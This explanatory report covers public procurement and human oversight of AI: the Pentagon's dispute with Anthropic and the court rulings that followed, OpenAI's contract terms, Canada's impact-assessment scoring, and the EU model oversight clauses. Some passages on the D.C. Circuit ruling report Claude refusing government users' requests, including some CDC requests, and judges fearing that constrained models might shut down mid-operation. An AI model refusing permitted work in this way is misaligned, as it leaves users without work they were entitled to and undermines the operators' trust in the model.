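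Surveillance is subject to more law, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If an agency lawfully holds records on millions of Americans, more than its staff could read, a model could read them all and compile a profile of each person. Rules written with human readers in mind might not prevent this.

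Neither the directive nor Anthropic's ban settles how carefully people must check targets that an AI system suggests. The military relied heavily on Claude for targeting in Iran and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds or less. Fox News reports that the military said humans made the final calls. Many people may have worked in parallel and may have checked some targets long before the strikes, but human approval alone does not show that anyone had time to question the AI's suggestions.

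### Refusal and designation

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft terms from December to March. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Invoking the Act would imply that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating its maker a supply chain risk.

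Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, including work unrelated to defense. On March 3 he signed a formal determination, which relied on two statutes that let the government exclude suppliers whose products endanger its systems. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

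The negotiations continued for another day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. According to Tillipman, the published terms permit "any lawful use" and address autonomous weapons and surveillance by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI's contract therefore requires human control of weapons only where the government's own rules do.

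OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today". If so, the current directive might still apply to OpenAI's models even if the Pentagon weakened it for everyone else. But OpenAI had not released the full contract when Tillipman wrote in March, so outsiders could not tell how this would work or who would enforce it.

After a public backlash, OpenAI announced amendments by March 2. The new terms state that the government will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. OpenAI also said Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could undo much of this protection. If an analyst asks the model to summarise foreign messages and the output includes details about Americans, the Pentagon could reply that it never set out to monitor them.

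OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards matter more than the wording. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters and involves staff with security clearances. Unlike Anthropic's bans, these controls could stop a prohibited use as it happens. But it is unclear whether OpenAI may block a use that the law permits, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's having some real-time control after rejecting Anthropic's written limits, probably because the important difference was who would interpret the limits.

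### A vendor's veto or a seller's refusal

According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon's position is that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. This is a strong argument because, as with GSA's draft licence, officials are publicly accountable in a way that a seller is not. Commanders also need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a ban. That would be a serious handicap in an emergency. The military also buys from many companies, and it could hardly plan an operation around a different set of restrictions for each.

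Anthropic argued mainly from its knowledge of Claude, which it had trained and tested and considered too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. A manufacturer has good reason not to sell a product for uses in which it expects the product to fail. Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it offered to help replace Claude if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. The Pentagon could then have carried out the same operations with another model or with human staff, so Anthropic's refusal gave it little power to block them.

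A vendor's limits on use matter more as the military comes to depend on its product. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Still, the two positions are largely compatible, since the Pentagon can insist on its terms and Anthropic can decline to sell. The designation went further because it also stopped other contractors from using Claude in their defense work.

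### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other statute. MeriTalk reported that month that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25.

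| Issue | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
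| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin said that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but she found that it had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin answered that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude. The government also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk.

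She found little evidence for that fear. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, gave the Pentagon's judgment more weight. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, writes in its analysis *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 act to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On this reading, a company can pose a supply chain risk by openly training its model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

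Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this dispute to media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority feared "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail.

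In Lin's less alarming account of similar incidents, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the military operation.

The majority's better answer to Anthropic's point that it has no "kill switch" was that the military will want new versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. But every AI developer has this power over its next model. An unexpected refusal would also be more likely to come from a model's general training than from Anthropic's two contractual bans, and accepting the Pentagon's term would not have changed Claude's training.

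The 2018 act allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. More generally, the majority held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

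Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so the act covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contracts. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She did not reach the First Amendment question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

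The phrase "any person" favors the majority, since Congress could have written "adversary", as it did in the older statute. The law's purpose probably favors Henderson. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms even though the legislative history showed that Congress had other threats in mind.

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.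 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### "Regulation by contract"

Tillipman calls the broader practice "regulation by contract" and considers it a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only its signatories, who can negotiate and amend it without public debate. Many military AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, as Anthropic's 2025 award was. These fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so its standard clauses and dispute procedures do not apply unless the parties add them.

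The remedies also come too late to prevent the use a company objects to. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to the government's conduct usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. It may have a right to terminate, but only after the use has happened. And when another firm builds the model into its own platform, as Palantir did with Claude, the developer's agreement with the government may not cover use through that platform.

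These objections apply to Anthropic's bans as well as to the Pentagon's term. A company can drop its own limits under commercial pressure, and the public has no right to enforce them. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle such questions instead.

A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the law still constrains the government under "any lawful use", and Tillipman agrees that the Fourth Amendment binds the government regardless of its contracts. The D.C. Circuit's majority would add that elected and appointed officials already have the authority to weigh these risks. A defender of Anthropic could argue that Congress may take years to act, and that a contractual ban is better than none until then. OpenAI could point to its filters, which work without anyone having to sue afterward.

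The last reply is the most practical, but it depends on the Pentagon continuing to tolerate those filters, and Hegseth's memorandum suggests that it may not. The replies also don't solve the problem of durability, since the parties can change a contract much faster than Congress can change a statute. OpenAI, for example, announced amendments to its terms within days of the deal.

### Effects on contractors, customers and rival vendors

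The dispute spread beyond defense because Trump's order covered every agency and Hegseth's covered every military contractor. Within about a week, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off or suspended access to Claude. A partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

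These figures come from Anthropic's own declarations, and worried customers may still stay. Lin's injunction limited the damage from late March onward. But other companies reported harm too. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), industry groups told the D.C. Circuit that the determination imposed significant compliance burdens. They had told Lin that companies were losing contracts and did not know what to do about products made with help from Anthropic's models.

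Tillipman reports that a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the top app in Apple's App Store. Parts of the government also remained interested in Anthropic. After the company announced its Mythos model in April, news reports indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

This is evidence that a purchasing dispute can disrupt private business, but there is much less evidence that the "any lawful use" term changed what private customers could buy. A hospital has no use for a licence that covers military operations, and a developer can keep its usual policy for its other customers. The clearest effect was on competition for government work. OpenAI accepted a form of the term that Anthropic had refused, and Altman predicted that at least one other company, probably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever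 you want." If a seller limits what a buyer may delegate to its model, the limit does little to restrain a buyer that can get an equally capable model without it.

### What publicity changed

The dispute was front-page news by late February, although purchasing terms rarely attract much public attention. The publicity helped to change OpenAI's contract. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and OpenAI announced its surveillance amendments soon afterwards. Retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic in court.

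But publicity also made it harder for Anthropic and the Pentagon to agree. Lin found that their private negotiations had remained respectful, and that Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. By Culpepper's account of quiet politics, companies lose influence when voters pay attention. OpenAI did make concessions to its critics, but Anthropic lost its defense business even though those critics supported its limits. The amendments Tillipman describes concern surveillance and intelligence agencies, and none requires more human control over weapons.

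## Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about each system, and the score determines whether a person must make the final decision. The American rules instead call for "suitable" oversight or "appropriate" judgment and leave officials to decide what that means. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for the federal government, issued the directive under its existing authority, so Parliament did not have to pass a law.

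The minister in charge launched the directive in March 2019, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). It took effect that April, and departments had a year to comply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in April 2023 extended it to the government's internal services. Further amendments followed in June 2025. The same party governed Canada throughout this period, so the directive has not been through a change of government like the one that ended OMB's first memoranda.

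### Scope and exclusions

The directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that these include systems that produce a score, recommendation or summary that an officer sees before making the final decision.

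Unlike the American test, Canada's directive does not require that a system's output be a principal basis for the decision. It applies when a caseworker uses AI to summarise a claimant's file before deciding eligibility. It also applies to a tool that screens résumés to choose who gets an interview, and to a pilot that affects real clients. It covers software that isn't AI, such as a set of fixed rules, if the software replaces or assists judgment. It does not cover simple calculations or criteria taken straight from legislation, such as a minimum age.

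About 97 institutions must follow the directive. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's own statute, or to the Canadian Armed Forces, although it does apply to the Department of National Defence. National security systems are also excluded, but under the guide, departments should still meet as many requirements as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.

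A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception. In the United States, an agency's own chief AI officer grants waivers.

The exemption for older systems matters in immigration. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinook, a tool that has condensed visa files for officers since 2018. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the condensed information and issued generic refusals. The immigration department replied that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. Neither point would exempt a new tool under the current guide, but Chinook may be exempt because of its age.

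### What each level requires

The directive has four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact and are easy to reverse, while Level IV decisions have very high and often permanent effects. Software may make the final decision at Levels I and II, but a human must make it at Levels III and IV.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* drew that line in its April 2023 version. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the latest amendments, did not change it. The table lists the draft's requirements.

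| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Software may decide; people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Notice | Plain-language notice before the decision | Same as Level I | Notice must also direct clients to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
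| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of any denial or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Recourse | Tell clients how to challenge the decision | Same | Same | Same |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

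The 2023 version required no notice at Level I and allowed decisions at the two lower levels "without direct human involvement". The draft added quality checks and a power to override. It also made the individual explanation more useful for an appeal, because the department would have to tell the client which factors produced the output and how officers used it.

The directive is clearer than OMB's memorandum about who makes a decision, but not about how carefully that person must make it. At Level III, an officer could read the software's recommendation first and confirm it within a minute. The draft requires the officer to review the recommendation for "accuracy and appropriateness", but it sets no minimum time and does not require the officer to form a view independently.

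The draft proposed requiring departments to record human overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and to use these records to correct problems. The override records would show whether officers ever disagree with the system. OMB's inventory form does not cover overrides.

### How the assessment produces a level

Departments work out the level with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. They complete it at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, and must publish the final result. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, gives the current scoring:

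| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department first adds up the points from the 65 risk questions to get the raw impact score. The questions cover, for example, whether the algorithm can explain its outputs, how reversible the decision is and whether the system uses personal information.

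The mitigation questions cover safeguards such as audit trails, privacy protection and consultation. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points (62 of 77) deducts 15% from the raw score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing.

Finally, it expresses the result as a percentage of 169. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. A person must therefore make the final decision once the score reaches about 86 points, where Level III begins.

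The questions about the decision and its impact are worth a total of 60 points, or 36% of the maximum. A system could get the worst possible answer to all of them and still be at Level II, unless its data, technology and project details added about 26 points. Many systems that process sensitive personal data will easily score that many, but a simple program with tidy data could make very harmful decisions without reaching Level III.

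The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This rewards departments for not knowing, particularly when they buy software from a vendor that discloses little. The secretariat can ask for documentary evidence, and the department should know more by the second assessment, but it would be safer to score an unknown answer as a risk.

### One point across the line

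Suppose a department wants to buy software that approves or refuses disability benefits. Its answers to the risk questions add up to 90 points, or 53% of the maximum. Its 61 mitigation points are too few for a deduction, so the system is at Level III and a caseworker must make every final decision.

Before launch, the department adds a log of who changed the system's settings. If this answer is worth one point, the mitigation score rises to 62, just over 80%, so the department deducts 15% of 90, or 13.5 points. The new score is 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. The software may now refuse applicants by itself, and an assistant deputy minister can approve the system instead of the deputy head.

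The log is a good safeguard, but it doesn't help a sick applicant whose evidence the software misread, or lower the stakes for that applicant. Any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 can fall below the threshold this way, so departments that would otherwise have to pay caseworkers to decide have the strongest incentive to collect mitigation points.

Risk answers can have the same effect. A different system that scored 87 with no deduction would be at Level III. If the department had marked one three-point answer as unknown, the score would be 84, just under 50%, and no person would have to make the decision.

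Real scores can be very close to a threshold. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant to help clear a backlog of pay cases shows a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37. Under an earlier version of the scoring, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives a maximum raw score of 126 and a maximum mitigation score of 46, the department needed 36.8 mitigation points for the deduction. It qualified by 0.2 points, which reduced its score to 46. The system would have been at Level II even without the deduction.

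One employment insurance tool identifies claims that a recalculation would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it 30 points, or 24% of the old maximum, which puts it at Level I. Three more points would have put it at Level II, which requires peer review and notice to clients. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but a client whose claim the tool wrongly passed over may have no reason to ask.

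### Buying a system

Like an American agency, a Canadian department has to write what it needs from the seller into the contract. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a department that used proprietary software had to obtain and safeguard every released version of that software. The government also had to keep the right to access and test the system, and to let outsiders audit it, when a specific audit, investigation, enforcement action or court case required it.

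Old versions of the software are valuable evidence. If an applicant challenges a refusal from two years ago, an auditor can run the case on the version that produced the refusal, rather than the one the vendor sells now. But a company that offers a large language model over the internet would probably refuse to hand over each version.

The right to test is also limited to specific audits or proceedings, but departments must test for bias before launch and monitor outcomes afterward. A careful contracting officer would therefore ask for routine testing access as well. The secretariat tells departments to consult their lawyers before buying, partly because a vendor's licence or trade secrets may restrict testing.

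The government also has a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers. A department that buys from the list must still complete the directive's assessment if the software will support administrative decisions, because prequalification covers only the company and the directive applies to a particular system and its use.

### The record since 2019

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* found that they had submitted only one assessment in the early period and that National Defence had not done one. There were five by the July before the 2023 amendments, according to The Logic's *Let us review the federal rules on AI less often, reviewers plead*. The officials reviewing the directive took the small number as evidence that the government used little AI.

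That was a weak inference, since departments might have been using AI without publishing assessments. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported in April 2024 that the public register had 18 assessments, while researchers had found hundreds of uses of AI. By August the register had 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Departments have continued to publish assessments. Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) contains a March 2026 assessment of an assistant for pay staff.

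The government released its first register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems at 42 institutions, with about 160 (39%) in production. Assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, "and some are", the law professor Teresa Scassa wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. There are well over a hundred fewer published assessments than systems in production, but not every system needs one. Many do not support administrative decisions, and others predate the directive or belong to excluded institutions. The gap is still large enough that someone should check it, but the register makes this hard because its entries rarely explain how staff use their discretion or what training they get.

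The Government of Canada describes the register as an early version compiled partly from assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to Parliament. The government evidently had no complete list of its systems, so it could not have known which ones lacked an assessment.

Even a published assessment may not help the people it concerns. The immigration department published one, with a peer review by the National Research Council, for a system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das and colleagues compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's cases, and they experienced the wait as a harm, which the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post on Reddit may be unusually frustrated. But the finding about waiting matters for human control, because a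 sorting system affects how long people wait even when an officer makes every final decision.

The Treasury Board can punish non-compliance with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, and the 2023 version of the directive referred to consequences for institutions and individuals. The 2024 draft removed that section, although the board's powers under the act do not depend on it. The draft would also have required departments to send the secretariat a summary, before launching a system, of how it meets the directive. The secretariat would have had to publish a yearly summary of departments' reports. These checks would probably be more effective than an unused penalty, because the secretariat would learn about a system before it affected anyone.

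### Reuse outside the federal government

Anyone can copy the questionnaire for free. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites people outside the government to use the software under an open-source licence. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* offers the code to public bodies and others, and the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the tool in a catalogue for users in many countries. These listings make it easier for governments to copy the questionnaire, but they are not evidence that a particular government has adopted the scoring or the rule on final decisions.

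There is even less evidence of spillover to private markets. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) examines the Canadian questionnaire alongside one for US agencies and one that Microsoft published in 2022. Microsoft requires assessments of all its AI systems, but it could have adopted this practice and a similar form without Canada's influence.

The directive's design also makes spillover through vendors less likely. The department completes the questionnaire, and the score depends on how that department uses the system, so a vendor cannot earn a Level II rating once and advertise it to insurers. Peer review is a more promising route for spillover because the reviewer, unlike OMB's, may be a university researcher or a contractor. But 22 assessments in more than five years would not have given outside reviewers much work.

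## Model contract clauses in Europe, Britain and Australia

Canada's directive sets out when a person must make the decision but leaves departments to write the contract. Amsterdam drafted standard contract terms for buying algorithms, which grew into model clauses that any public buyer in the European Union can attach to an AI purchase. The clauses list what a person overseeing the system must be able to do, in words taken almost directly from the EU's AI Act. Buyers do not have to use them, and the Act's own oversight duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

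### From Amsterdam's terms to the EU clauses

Dutch municipalities were increasingly using software that affected residents' lives, as the lawyer Jeroen Naves (2021) noted in *Standard Clauses for fair use of Algorithmic Systems*. Many ethical frameworks called for such systems to be transparent, but officials still had to work out what to put in a contract. Amsterdam began work on contract terms in late 2019, according to NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, or in 2018, according to Naves (2023) in *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI*.

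Prinsen and Naves (2023), in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, list three things Amsterdam wanted from suppliers: technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability. These mean, roughly, knowing how the software works, how the supplier developed it and why it produced a particular result. The contract terms supplemented the city's audit framework and its public register of algorithms. Naves's 2021 outline also has headings for quality and continuity, but none for human oversight. Understanding a system makes people better able to overrule it, but a right to information does not give them a way to do so.

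Human oversight became part of the clauses with the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. Naves worked with two Commission departments on a European version that followed the proposal and added articles from Amsterdam's terms. Living-in.EU's *New Version of AI Clauses available for discussion* describes a roundtable to review the draft with a European audience. A Commission-supported network of public buyers published the clauses in September 2023. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* presents the 2025 revision, which came with a commentary.

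The revision followed feedback from a pilot phase, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. It mainly aligned the text with the final Act. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells called the changes "really minor" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. The Commission still describes the clauses as a working document and not its official position, and buyers take full responsibility for using them.

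### The full and light versions

The full version is for AI that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits or a job. The light version is for other AI that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Buyers can use either version for simple rule-based software, since the European Commission (2023) recognised that it may also need control and transparency.

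Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* compares the two versions article by article. The main differences are these:

| Term | Full version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Included | Same |
| Supplier's quality management system | Included | Absent |
| Conformity assessment before delivery | Included | Absent |
| Audit by the buyer | Included | Absent |
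| Help explaining individual decisions | Optional | Included |
| Help assessing effects on fundamental rights | Optional | Included |

The light version includes the same promise of human oversight but gives the buyer no right to audit the supplier's compliance with it. Sanchez-Graells expected in 2023 that most public purchases would fall under the light version, and warned that buyers who start from it may not realise what it leaves out.

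Governments may have little power to correct this by law. In *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells argued, based on a draft of the Act, that it would stop member states from imposing the high-risk duties on all public uses of AI. If he is right, a city that wants those duties to apply to a lower-risk system has to include them in its contract with the supplier.

### What the oversight article requires

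Under the full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI (‘MCC-AI-High-Risk’)* (2025), the supplier must design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Before delivery, the supplier must build in measures that enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
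- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the same five items in nearly the same words. They are more specific than OMB's "suitable" oversight, and an engineer could build most of them. But they do not require a person to make any decision. A program that refuses benefit claims automatically could comply, as long as staff can reverse a refusal. The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a supplier might argue that a warning on the screen is enough to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

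The larger gap is that nothing in the article obliges the public body to assign anyone to oversee the system, although it mentions the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". Article 26 of the Act does require the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 also distinguishes measures that the provider builds in from measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. The model clauses copy the sentence that introduces these two types of measures but leave out both types.

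| Matter | Full model clauses | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Means to understand, override and stop the system | Supplier builds them in before delivery | Provider builds them in before sale |
| Competent staff to oversee it | No duty on the buyer | Deployer must assign them |
| Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition | No special rule | Two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions |
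| Breach | Default under the contract | Fines and orders from public authorities |

The clauses impose some duties on the buyer, such as paying for an outside auditor, although they understandably concentrate on suppliers. They could reasonably have included a duty to staff the oversight. A supplier might welcome that duty, since it could otherwise be blamed when an overworked caseworker approves a bad recommendation.

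The clauses let the buyer be more precise in one place, an optional paragraph that requires the supplier to implement the oversight measures in Annex F. The Commission left that annex blank for the buyer to complete, along with others, including the one on accuracy. Sanchez-Graells therefore calls the clauses an empty shell, although he finds the list of overseers' abilities useful. He expects buyers to refer to technical standards that others write, negotiate the details with the vendor or ask bidders to propose them. In each case the buyer ends up accepting someone else's rules. The few buyers with enough skill to complete the annexes well could probably manage without the clauses.

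### Evidence at delivery and remedies for breach

At delivery, the supplier must provide technical documentation that includes an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, along with signed test reports. The instructions for use must describe those measures. The supplier must also document the risks it identified and what it did about them. The system must be able to log events automatically, but real-time access to the logs is an optional term. Without that term, the buyer may have to wait until the contract ends to receive the logs the supplier holds.

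Most of this evidence comes from the supplier's own checks. The supplier carries out the conformity assessment, and "delivery" occurs when it tells the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions. The buyer can insist on a test in its own offices, where caseworkers could try the override on realistic claims. But the clauses have no procedure for accepting or rejecting the system, because the Commission expects buyers to attach them to a contract that already covers acceptance, payment and liability.

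A supplier that has reason to think the system breaches the clauses must correct the fault immediately and inform the buyer. The buyer may audit once a year, or after a substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairing any defects, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The buyer reimburses the supplier's reasonable audit costs unless the audit finds a failure.

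Read literally, the rule on default covers only breaches of the audit article, such as refusing to let the auditor in. The rest of the paragraph suggests that it should also cover a missing override, but a careful buyer would state this explicitly. The clauses set no fine for poor oversight and no right to terminate because of it, so both depend on the main contract and national law.

### Human oversight as a testable requirement

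Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, offer a method that buyers could use to fill in a blank annex. They start with an ethical principle, turn it into a requirement for how people and the system interact, and write that requirement as one of three kinds of procurement clause. A mandatory requirement sets a minimum that every bidder must meet. An evaluation criterion gives more points to a better design. An acceptance condition states how the buyer will check the result before the system goes into use.

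For oversight, they want the buyer to specify which decisions need human confirmation, how staff can override or suspend the system, where uncertain cases go and who has the right to do what. The first requirement in the table is their own example, and the other two apply the method to an agency buying software that recommends decisions on disability claims. The tests and figures are illustrative.

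| Requirement | Kind of clause | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| A human can override every recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision | Mandatory | Caseworkers override a sample of recommendations, and the agency looks for both entries in the log |
| The system issues no refusal until a caseworker confirms it | Mandatory | Testers try to issue refusals without confirmation, one at a time and in bulk |
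| The display helps caseworkers notice wrong recommendations | Evaluation criterion, with a minimum score for acceptance | Caseworkers review 100 old claims, ten with planted errors, and must catch at least eight |

The first two tests cover only the software, but Abbasi and colleagues also warn of controls that are technically present but unusable because of a poor interface or time pressure. The third test could detect this, which matters because experiments on human reviewers give little reason to assume that people will catch the errors.

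Testing people and software together is also the most likely to cause a dispute. If the caseworkers catch only six errors, the supplier will say they were careless or rushed. The agency therefore has to decide in advance how many minutes each claim gets. If it later halves that time to clear a backlog, the test result no longer reflects how the office works. The test thus forces the agency to plan its staffing, which the model clauses do not require.

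The model clauses require new documentation at least after every substantial modification of the system, but Abbasi and colleagues also want buyers to approve model updates and tell users about changes in behavior. The agency can repeat the third test on each new version, planting different errors so that staff can't answer from memory.

The method partly answers Sanchez-Graells's criticism, because the buyer sets the minimum and lets bidders compete above it. But someone still has to write the requirements, and O'Connell notes in *Beyond the Buzzwords* that the model clauses leave much of this work to procurement officers. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of fully drafted options for each annex, which would let a small town copy a good test instead of inventing one. Abbasi and colleagues derived their scheme from earlier research and have not yet tried it in a real purchase.

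### The AI Act's later timetable

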